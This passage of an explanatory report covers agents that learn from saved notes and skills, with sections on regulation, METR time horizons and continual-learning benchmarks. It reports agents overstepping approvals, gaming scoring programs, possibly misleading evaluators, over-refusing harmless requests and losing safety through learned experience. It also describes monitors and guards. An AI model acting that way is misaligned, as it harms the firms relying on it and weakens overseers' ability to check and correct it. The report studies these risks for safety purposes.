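This supports the claim that notes are easier to repair than weights, but the correction was possible because the log contained the correct information. A dream about March alone would leave the accounts agent's false lesson in place.

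A better model can also test a lesson before relying on it. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that Anthropic had several models answer questions about a database and learn from their wrong answers. The older Sonnet 4.6 saved untested guesses. Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole cycle, and its notes contained rules it had verified. The article also reports that memory helped less when a model was told to save only its failures. The skill of keeping good notes thus seems to come partly from the model's training, as one would expect from Amodei's argument.

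### Crowded and outdated stores

Even true lessons can get in the way. In the shopping tests, *ReasoningBank* worked best when it retrieved lessons from a single past task.

| Past tasks retrieved | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 39.0% |
| 1 | 49.7% |
| 2 | 46.0% |
| 3 | 45.5% |
| 4 | 44.4% |

Zhang and colleagues think nearly the opposite, that models work better with long, detailed notes and can pick out what matters for themselves. The two results conflict less than they seem to. *ReasoningBank* never removes duplicates or resolves conflicts between lessons, so each extra task it retrieves may bring in advice that repeats or contradicts the rest. ACE edits its entries and was tested on tasks where detailed knowledge of particular software helps. Zhang and colleagues also accept that some tasks need only one short rule.

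Anthropic's Pokémon games show a more extreme case of crowding. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had filled 413 files with almost a million characters of notes and had won one badge, the game's measure of progress. At one point it spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Claude Fable 5 had written about 43,000 characters in ten files and won four badges. It mostly saved strategies and rules it had worked out, and left out details such as its position and money, which it could always read off the screen. But Fable 5 is a much newer model and would probably have played better whatever notes it kept. Thomas also points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that these were single games described by the models' maker.

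Fable 5's habit would suit the accounts agent too. The agent should keep the freight rule in its notes but look up the number of unpaid invoices in the ledger, because that number changes every day.

Reorganising the notes is another remedy for crowding. Anthropic also tested dreaming on about 350,000 company documents, which the model turned into a wiki of linked pages. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* reports that the share of 25 test questions answered to the required standard rose from 13% after two dreaming sessions to 48% after 128. Combining the wiki with a search tool raised the overall score from 54% to 61%. This is more like a new employee reading the files, as Albanie imagined, than learning from mistakes, but it suggests that a large store can stay useful if somebody pays to have a model organise it.

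### Agents that mark their own work

An agent that judges its own attempts may save a failure as an example to follow. Ouyang and colleagues found that *ReasoningBank*'s judge was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, but this did little harm. When they simulated judges of different accuracy, the agent's success rate was similar for judges that were right 70% to 90% of the time, and highest with a perfect judge. A likely reason is that general advice, such as using a site's filters, is often sound even when it comes from an attempt that the judge mislabelled. A specific rule about which costs belong in March is more likely to be wrong if it comes from such an attempt.

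ACE's results on financial documents are less reassuring. On one task, labeling figures in company reports with the right accounting category, its accuracy was 76.7% when it received the correct answer after each attempt, compared with 70.7% for the model alone. Without the correct answers, accuracy fell to 67.3%, so the saved lessons made the model worse. On a second task, calculating with financial formulas, ACE improved on the model alone even without the answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences to the quality of the feedback, and a wrong accounting category, like a missing freight cost, doesn't produce an error message for the model to learn from.

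Anthropic uses a separate grader so that agents don't grade their own work. The developer writes a list of requirements, and another copy of the model checks the result against the list without seeing the agent's reasoning. If something is missing, the agent tries again, by default up to three times, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*. In Anthropic's own tests, this raised success rates by up to 10 points. The separate grader should stop an agent from persuading its grader to accept poor work, but it won't reveal a requirement that nobody thought to list. A firm that already knew to list "include freight on goods already received" would have little need for an agent to discover that requirement.

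For work like the accounts, delaying the verdict would probably help more. The harness could mark every lesson from March as provisional, record the documents it is based on, and confirm it only when the April bills have arrived. *ReasoningBank* and ACE save lessons straight after each attempt. Dreaming could run later, since it can read several months of sessions together, but the developer would have to schedule it for after the bills arrive and make sure the agent doesn't rely on unconfirmed lessons in the meantime.

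## The case for limiting how agents change after testing

Waiting for the April bills before confirming a lesson would keep false rules about freight out of the agent's notes, but it wouldn't show whether the agent is still as safe as when its developer tested it. A safety test applies only to the agent with the weights, memory, tools and harness it had that day. If the agent later rewrites any of these, it may behave in ways the test didn't cover, even if the vendor hasn't released anything new. People worried about this want to limit how much an agent can change before somebody tests it again.

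The change can be small and well meant. Suppose the finance director is travelling and tells the agent to pay one urgent invoice without waiting for his approval. The agent then saves the note "Urgent invoices don't need the director's approval." The instruction and the payment were both legitimate, but the note turns permission for one invoice into a standing rule. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, that much of the danger arises this way, when an agent keeps harmless information longer, gives it more authority or applies it more widely than its source intended. They therefore propose checking safety at each such change, and again when the agent uses the result.

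Several experiments suggest that the vendor can't rely on a change's subject to decide whether to retest the agent. Retesting only after changes to sensitive matters would be enough if other changes, such as a note about freight, never affected whether the agent would agree to forge an invoice.

### What harmless experience does to safety

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues ran early tests on agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the fixed order of steps in which the harness calls the model). In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), Liu, Fu and Ho measured the effect on weights in three other models.

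| What changed | Experiment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Liu and colleagues: three small models trained for 500 steps on problems they had generated | Refused 96–99% of harmful requests | Refused about 70–75% |
| Memory | Shao and colleagues: a coding agent saved strategies over three rounds of software problems | Refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests | Refused 54.4% |
| Tools | Shao and colleagues: eight models wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one | No comparison | Unsafe in 65.5% of cases |
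| Workflow | Shao and colleagues: a search program revised a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds to raise its scores | Refused 36.3% of harmful coding requests | Refused 5.6% |

Shao and colleagues tested two models every ten steps as self-training updated their weights, and found that the models gradually became less safe. Such training can have this effect even when the data contains nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Liu and colleagues instead tried to prevent the loss of safety by identifying the internal features that cause a model to refuse, fewer than 2% of the total, and penalising changes to them during training. They tested only models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and report that the penalty preserved refusals better than rewarding safe answers did, with little loss of ability.

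Agents with memory could change abruptly. A simulated customer-service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn high ratings, and its behaviour quickly became unsafe. Telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules helped, but the coding agent's refusal rate rose only from 54.4% to 66.9%.

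The tool result is harder to interpret. In slightly more than half of the unsafe cases, the saved tool had a flaw. In the rest, the tool was sound, but the agent skipped a check that the new task needed. Shao and colleagues didn't compare these agents with ones that wrote a fresh tool each time, so the experiment shows that saved tools can carry flaws into later work, but not whether saving them made the agents less safe.

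The revised workflow, which looked harmless, had the model write three answers and then choose among them. When the request was harmful, the model tended to choose the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful.

These results came from one study, often with a single agent for each kind of change. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of memory more thoroughly in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, using seven models and experience from harmless tasks alone. All seven became less safe. With *ReasoningBank*, the system that saves general lessons from past attempts, the share of harmful web requests that GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 51%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's share rose from 17% to 22%. When the researchers replaced the lessons with the same amount of extra instructions, the figures were 38% and 17%, so the increase came from the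 content of the lessons and not the longer prompt.

They attribute this to lessons from completed tasks, which teach an agent how to get things done but rarely when to stop. Retrieving more lessons at once made the agents even less safe. Letting them also save examples of refusals reduced the harm, but they then began to refuse harmless requests.

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, November 2026) reported a similar pattern for skills. Across five models and three benchmarks, skills drawn from harmless work raised success on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points, and raised the share of harmful requests on which the agent did something unsafe by the same amount. In one example, an agent without skills refused to microwave a mobile phone. With general instructions for handling household objects, it put the phone in and turned the microwave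 on. Refining the skills on harmless tasks for another 100 steps raised success by a further 9.6 points and unsafe behaviour by a further 4.9 points.

Skills written by human experts had the same effect, so self-modification isn't the underlying cause. Clear procedures seem to make an agent better at doing whatever it is asked to do. But a vendor can test an agent with expert-written skills before releasing it, which isn't possible for skills the agent writes after release.

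The form of the experience also mattered. Zhang, Shen and colleagues compared finished skills with the raw logs they were made from, using one model, Qwen3-30B. On household tasks, the skills raised the share of unsafe runs from 71.3% to 86.7%, while the logs left it at 70.7%. On the other two benchmarks, the skills raised the unsafe share by 7.9 and 12.4 points, and the logs raised it by 2.0 and 6.2. Turning a log into a reusable procedure makes it valuable for later work but apparently also creates much of the risk.

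Nearly all these experiments measure how agents respond to harmful requests, which an accounts agent seldom receives. They also use small or older models, and the leading models of late 2026 may resist the effect better. Still, the direction of the results is consistent enough that a vendor can't assume a change is safe just because its subject is harmless.

### Rules for systems that keep learning

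The EU's AI Act has providers declare in advance how their learning systems will change. A *high-risk* system, such as one that ranks job applicants, must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a system that keeps learning in use, however, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

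Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the exception applies only while the system stays within the bounds of the original risk assessment. A provider therefore has to decide how broad to make that assessment. A broader one costs more at the start but may avoid repeat assessments later.

One of his hypothetical cases shows a problem that such a rule can miss. A hospital uses one program to score patients' risk before surgery and another to watch for deterioration afterwards. The second program's alarm settings depend on the first program's score. The first program's maker recalibrates it under a declared plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The second program now receives scores unlike those its maker validated it on, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

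The rule is hard to apply to general-purpose agents. Nobody has assessed them for one defined purpose, so there is no agreed baseline for measuring changes. Schnurr also points out that an agent with tools might take on high-risk work, such as comparing job applicants, without anyone deciding to use it for that. An agent that only keeps a firm's books would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

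The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start date at 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Most systems on the market before those dates will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, which gives providers a reason to avoid changing older systems.

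The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a medical device together with a *predetermined change control plan*, which lets the manufacturer make the planned changes without a new submission. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for such plans in December 2022. In its final guidance on AI devices, from December 2024, the agency asks the manufacturer to describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. A plan may include automatic updates and updates that differ from one hospital to another.

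A similar plan for the accounts agent might let it save notes about billing dates and methods of estimating costs, but forbid any note about who approves payments. Each new note would have to pass a rerun of the last three months' accounts. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a personal assistant, because nobody knows in advance what its user will ask for.

In 2025, Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks tied retesting mainly to new or more capable models. Anthropic's also called for a full assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. OpenAI's extended to significant changes in how it deployed an existing model, if those changes meant its earlier findings no longer reasonably applied. An agent's growing memory could arguably qualify under either framework, but neither said how many saved notes or skills would require retesting.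 Developers can test the effect of memory, as the report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) does by comparing models with and without memories of past successes.

### From frozen releases to free change

The strictest option is to freeze each release. The agent can read whatever a task requires but keeps nothing afterwards, and the vendor adds any lessons to the next tested version. This keeps the test results relevant, but the agent repeats its mistakes. A frozen accounts agent would leave out the freight every month until the next release, unless somebody added the rule to its instructions. Freezing also preserves existing faults. Qwen3-30B, for example, was unsafe on 71.3% of the harmful household requests before it had any skills. A frozen agent can also still change within a task. If it spends days on one job, its context window fills with its own experience,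 which could have some of the same effects as saved lessons.

A looser option is to have a person approve each change before the agent can use it. Anthropic lets developers choose this for dreaming, its process for reorganising an agent's notes. The bookkeeper could then read the false lesson about matched payments and reject it, which she couldn't do if it were stored in the model's weights.

If the agent saved five notes a day and the bookkeeper needed two minutes to check each one before approving it, she would spend ten minutes a day on approvals. A vendor reviewing notes for 1,000 such customers would need about 21 full-time reviewers.

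More seriously, a reviewer may find nothing wrong with what an agent has learned. The skills in the experiment by Zhang, Shen and colleagues contained no harmful instructions, and any sensible person would approve a correct procedure for using a microwave. Reading what an agent has learned is a good defence against false or malicious lessons but a weak one against a general increase in the agent's tendency to act, which shows up only when somebody tests the agent with its notes loaded.

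Automatic checks take less work than human approval and can run on every change. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeEvolve, a system that checks the skills an agent writes. When an agent writes a skill, a model rates its risk and marks any unsafe passages. The system can delete or narrow those passages but can't add anything. When the agent later looks for a skill, the system weighs each candidate's usefulness against its risk. It also retires skills that keep appearing in harmful runs.

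The researchers tested SafeEvolve under hard conditions, in which half of the learning tasks were malicious. Without protection, all 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into a later session of harmless tasks. On one agent, SafeEvolve reduced that session's harm rate from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also removed steps that later work needed. A second version first tests each repaired skill on harmless tasks. If the repair breaks something useful, it puts the original skill in a reversible quarantine instead. The second version cut the harm rate by 16.0 points and kept usefulness within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent's.

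Such checks depend on a model recognising the problem. They may also become less reliable as agents improve. Jaiswal (2026) warns in *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI* that agents in a self-improvement loop may learn to mislead their evaluators.

If a bad change gets through, the operator can roll the agent back. In one experiment in *MemEvoBench* (2026), models gave far fewer unsafe responses once the researchers removed the altered memory. Removing a lesson is harder once it has spread. The note about urgent invoices might have shaped a payment script, a monthly summary and another agent's instructions, and deleting the note would leave all three in place. Chen, Feng and colleagues found little research on repairing material derived from a bad lesson, or on whether a problem returns when the agent starts learning again.

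The loosest option is to let the agent change freely and monitor what it does. The firm benefits from every useful lesson immediately, but some harm may happen before anyone notices. The customer-service agent that learned to give refunds had looked safe for dozens of rounds, so its earlier record gave no warning. Monitoring has to cover actions as well as results. Of 50 runs that became unsafe when Zhang, Shen and colleagues added skills, 24 never achieved the harmful goal, and a monitor that counted only completed harm would have missed those 24.

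The same researchers tested a guard that checks each action before it happens and stops the run if the action looks unsafe. The guard limits what the agent does rather than what it learns. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B.

| Benchmark | Measure | Original agent | Guard only | Skills only | Skills and guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | Success on harmless tasks | 62.2% | 62.2% | 70.3% | 67.6% |
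| | Unsafe runs on harmful requests | 71.3% | 38.7% | 86.7% | 44.0% |
| Online services and other tools | Success on harmless tasks | 69.2% | 58.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% |
| | Unsafe runs on harmful requests | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.7% | 6.9% |
| Computer use | Success on harmless tasks | 50.8% | 50.8% | 60.0% | 52.3% |
| | Unsafe runs on harmful requests | 53.8% | 16.9% | 66.2% | 20.0% |

With both skills and the guard, the agent was safer and more successful than the original on all three benchmarks, which is a good argument against relying mainly on freezing agents for protection. With the guard in place, adding skills raised the unsafe share by 0 to 5.3 points and success by 1.5 to 13.1 points. But 44% is still a poor result for household safety, and a guard can stop only actions that look wrong. It might block an unapproved payment, but it would let through a report that left out the freight.

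A firm can also apply different limits to different changes. The import firm might let its agent save facts about suppliers freely, require the bookkeeper's approval for any note about payments, and allow changes to the weights only through the vendor's tested releases. The firm would still need to retest the whole agent from time to time, because notes can together shift it towards acting even when the bookkeeper was right to approve each one.

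## How far agents get on long tasks without earlier experience

A firm loses little by freezing its agent if the agent can finish long tasks without having learned from earlier ones. Otherwise, freezing may rule out the work the firm most wants done. The main evidence comes from METR's measurements of time horizons.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

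The example tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* range from three seconds to eight hours. In the shortest, the agent identifies which of four files is a shell script. In a nine-minute task, it fixes a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

Agents then attempt the same tasks several times, and METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks that produce a score, the pass mark is based on human performance. For seven research-engineering tasks, for example, the pass mark is the average score that people reached in about eight hours.

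Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, as *p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^*β*. When a task is as long as the horizon, the odds are even.

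Suppose an imaginary agent attempts two tasks at each of four lengths, six times each.

| Length of task | Successes out of 12 | Success rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 11 | 92% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 7 | 58% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 5 | 42% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 8% | 11% |

The best-fitting curve has *h* = 2 hours and *β* = 1, so the odds of success are two hours divided by the length of the task. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. The real models in the 2025 paper had 80% horizons between a quarter and a sixth of their 50% horizons.

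The same curve would put the 99% horizon at 73 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result a lot.

### What the agents carry from one task to the next

METR launches six independent runs of each task. In each run, the agent works in the task's environment until it finishes or reaches a limit on tokens or time. In theory, all of the roughly 1,000 runs could finish in about a day. METR describes no memory that carries over from one run to the next, and the formula has no term for how many tasks an agent has already done, so the agents appear to be stateless.

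These agents still have the model's training, which may include a lot of practice on similar work. METR's staff also learn from earlier runs. Before the main test, they try the agent on a small, separate set of tasks, choose a harness, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. A careful vendor would do much the same before a release.

The choice of harness can change the result. METR (2026) moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and compared the two on the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 with Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 minutes to 78. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate, but two of the five models, o3 and GPT-4o, had significantly higher task scores on METR's own software.

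Agents can also learn during a run, and time horizons have grown partly because agents have gotten better at this. The 2025 paper sorted a sample of failed runs by cause. In 12 of 31 GPT-4 failures, the model kept repeating an action that didn't work. The later model o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failures, and half of its failures came from giving up too early. The tasks o1 failed were harder, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but they fit the paper's conclusion that newer models adapt better to their mistakes.

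### From two seconds to a working week

In the 2025 paper, METR tested 12 frontier models released since 2019 on 170 tasks. GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3's was 110 minutes. Over the period, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. If that rate continued, agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

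In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The table gives results from this suite. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

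| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
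| Claude Mythos Preview | About 16 hours | At the limit of what the suite can measure |

Some of these figures changed a lot when METR changed the tasks, even though the models were the same. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes on the old suite to 214 on the new one, while the horizon for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. Because horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, progress looked faster, with the doubling time falling from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for the trend since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Reports that the horizon doubles "every four months" refer to the recent trend, which is much steeper than the trend since 2019.

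The intervals near the bottom of the table are wide because the suite has few tasks that the best agents fail. With all four lengths of task, the imaginary agent's estimated horizon is 120 minutes, and one more success on the one-hour tasks would raise it to about 136. If the suite contained only the 15-minute and one-hour tasks, the estimate would be 75 minutes, and the same extra success would raise it to 105. The horizon would then be longer than the longest task, so the estimate would be extrapolated from very little evidence.

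By February 2026 the real suite was close to this position. Opus 4.6 solved some of its hardest tasks, which left METR without a good upper bound on the model's time horizon. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, and Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether progress had accelerated or the jump was a statistical artifact. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was about four hours.

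Cheating can also distort the figures. An agent may find a way to pass the scoring program without doing the task, and a longer horizon would then partly measure its skill at cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people review each flagged run before the final scoring. METR also changed or removed tasks in the January revision, some of them because they had been easy to cheat on.

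METR published a larger revision on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research. They added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to figures from The Information cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

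An independent estimate came out close to this. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's general index of model capability to extrapolate the horizon and arrived at 30 to 40 hours, as Naam recounts. (The agreement is less impressive than it looks, since Todd's method relies on the past relationship between such scores and METR's own horizons.)

If a working week is 40 hours and the 3.6-month doubling continues, the horizon will reach a working month around the middle of 2027, about a year before the earliest date in METR's 2025 forecast. The horizon is shorter for a buyer who needs a higher success rate. If the week is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, and the 80% horizon is still a quarter to a sixth as long, the 80% horizon is roughly one working day.

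### Objections to the tasks and the timings

Nathan Witkin thinks the measurements reveal almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects first that the tasks are unrealistic, and much of his evidence comes from METR's own list of the ways in which they differ from real work:

- A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended it can be and how much it depends on value judgements.
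- No task involves working with or against other agents.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Very few tasks punish mistakes.

The monthly accounts differ from METR's tasks in most of these ways. The accounts agent has to get receipts from busy colleagues. If it sends the director a wrong report, he may act on it before anyone notices the error, and the agent can't start the month again.

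METR looked into this problem in the 2025 paper by rating its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. At a given length, models did worse on the messier tasks. But they improved at about the same rate on messy tasks as on tidy ones, with no sign of a plateau. In later work, METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though the horizons differed greatly. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

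This is a reasonable defence of the trend, but it does little to support any particular figure, because a horizon of one week on METR's tasks could be a horizon of one hour in another occupation. The comparison also can't show how fast agents improve at work that no program can score, because even its messiest tasks were scored automatically. METR has also found that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of relying on the scoring program.

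Witkin's other main objection is that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. The 2025 paper used more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours, which isn't tiny by the standards of such tests. But most of the people timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they weren't typical workers. A slower group would take longer on each task, which would raise the agents' measured horizons. This bias therefore makes agents look worse than they are in a comparison with ordinary programmers.

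METR also leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at the two sets of longer tasks succeeded. This makes hard tasks look shorter, because people who gave up but would have needed much longer aren't counted. But the times are probably too long for staff who already know a project, as the comparison with new hires suggested.

A constant error of this kind would change every horizon by the same factor but leave the doubling time the same. If every human time were ten times too long, then at 3.6 months per doubling, agents would reach any given horizon only about a year later than METR's figures imply.

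An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious, because it would change the trend itself. METR also has the least data on the longest tasks. In the January 2026 suite, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Faisal notes that human times in the November suite are mostly estimates. If the estimators tended to double the length of week-long tasks but got one-hour tasks right, the trend would overstate recent growth. The opposite error is just as possible, since people often underestimate how long large projects take. METR could settle this by paying people to do more of the long tasks, but that would be slow and expensive.

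Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but finds human completion time a strange measure of difficulty. One task is to write a program that processes payments from different time zones and in different currencies. Its specification is 3,000 words long, and experts needed an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. They may have spent much of that time keeping track of the rules, which might be easy for a model, yet the same model could fail at a puzzle that takes a person two minutes.

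Human time is nevertheless a good guide on average. In the 2025 paper, its logarithm accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' success rates. It is less reliable for a single task, because tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for models. A suite that happened to include many tasks that are easy for models would raise every model's horizon. METR is therefore more confident about the rate of growth than about any one model's horizon.

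### Self-contained tasks and ordinary jobs

Horizons grew from two seconds with GPT-2 to around a working week with the models of late 2026, or some 16 doublings. Under METR's published method, agents carry nothing from one task to the next. If METR ran the November tasks the same way, better models, better harnesses and better learning within a task were enough to produce all of this growth without any learning from earlier tasks. This is the most relevant result for agents that learn, and it holds despite the objections above.

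METR doesn't count a set of short tasks as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems wouldn't be a thousand-hour task, because many people could split them up and solve them in parallel. By the same rule, the 2,000 receipts would count as a very short task that the agent repeats.

The result doesn't extend to ordinary jobs, because the tasks are self-contained. If METR turned the March accounts into a test, it would have to tell the agent that freight bills arrive three weeks late, or remove the delay, because an outside accountant couldn't be expected to know about it. A stateless agent could then close the books correctly, but only because the instructions contained what the bookkeeper's correction would have taught it. Making the tasks fair in this way removes most of what an agent would learn from working at the firm.

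Agents do much worse on companies' real work than the headline time horizon would suggest. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks of two to four hours (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026). Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. A lack of experience could explain such gaps, but so could vague instructions and results that are hard to check.

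METR's time horizons are best read as measures of what agents can do without experience from earlier tasks. An agent with saved notes from fifty debugging tasks might do the next one faster, or succeed where an agent without notes fails. METR doesn't compare the two, so its results don't show whether experience would help on its tasks.

The judgment tasks in the November update are closer to ordinary work. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

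Models have been getting better at this kind of work. According to Faisal, every model's evaluation designs were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". There are only a few such tasks, so they give little idea of how fast the improvement will continue.

One explanation for the weak results is that no program can check whether a research idea is good, which makes this kind of work hard to train by reinforcement learning. If so, the agents would need better training, and saved experience might not help much.

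Missing background is another possible explanation, especially for the evaluation-design task. METR's researchers know which evaluations they have already tried, which ones broke, and what they want to find out next. A new colleague would probably produce some useless designs too, and would learn from hearing why they were useless. Missing background explains the results on philosophical arguments less well, because judging an argument takes much less knowledge of any one workplace. We can't tell from METR's result whether the cause was poor judgement or missing background. Separating the two would require showing an agent the researchers' verdicts on its first ten designs, asking for an eleventh, and comparing it with the work of an agent that had never seen the verdicts.

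## Whether experience makes agents better at new tasks

METR's results on evaluation design don't show whether an agent would improve after seeing the researchers' verdicts on its earlier designs. In 2026, three research groups studied similar questions on other kinds of work by comparing experienced agents with copies that had no experience. Experience usually helped, sometimes a great deal, but it made some agents worse, and others ignored much of what they had saved.

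A good score on a series of related tasks doesn't by itself show learning. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), agents worked through 120 series of professional assignments. Each series had five levels, later levels built on earlier ones, and an agent had to pass one level to reach the next. The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, passed 79% of the first levels when it had a single attempt at each. It then passed 62% of the second levels it reached, 76% of the third, 67% of the fourth and 80% of the fifth. Later levels had longer checklists, so these pass rates could reflect learning, but the series in which the agent got that far may also have been easier. The same possibility makes the falling failure rates in METR's data hard to interpret. The CLE Team, which built the exam, notes that measuring the value of retained knowledge would require a matching run that resets the agent's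 memory before each task.

### New problems in a familiar setting

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) did run each agent both ways in *Continual Learning Bench*. They built six series of problems, each with hidden regularities that a model couldn't know from training but could work out while solving the problems. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

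In the database series, for example, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews in three product groups. The column names are obscure abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers each question. A correct answer scores the fraction of the 15 queries left unused, and a wrong answer scores zero. An agent that needs three queries to find the right column scores 0.8, and one that remembers the column and needs only one query scores 0.93.

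After question 20, the researchers change the database. For electronics, they add a new price column but leave the old one in place. For musical instruments, they add a new table of product attributes and keep an incomplete copy of the old table under another name. An agent that relies on what it learned earlier can therefore get a wrong answer that looks fine. An outdated freight note would mislead the accounts agent in the same way.

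The researchers calculate the gain from experience on each problem. Because some tasks leave more room for improvement than others, they also divide the average gain by the room available:

normalised gain = (*H* − *F*) / (*M* − *F*)

The normalised gain is (*H* − *F*)/(*M* − *F*), where *H* is the average score with history, *F* is the average score from a fresh start, and *M* is the highest possible average. If experience raises one agent's score from 0.50 to 0.62 out of 1, its normalised gain is 0.12/0.50, or 0.24. If experience raises another's from 0.20 to 0.44, the gain is 0.24/0.80, or 0.30. The second agent learned more by this measure, but a buyer who only wants the work done well should still choose the first, because its final score is higher.

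The table shows results for the two models that the researchers tested with several ways of keeping experience. The cost covers one pass through all six series.

| How the agent kept its experience | Model | Normalised gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
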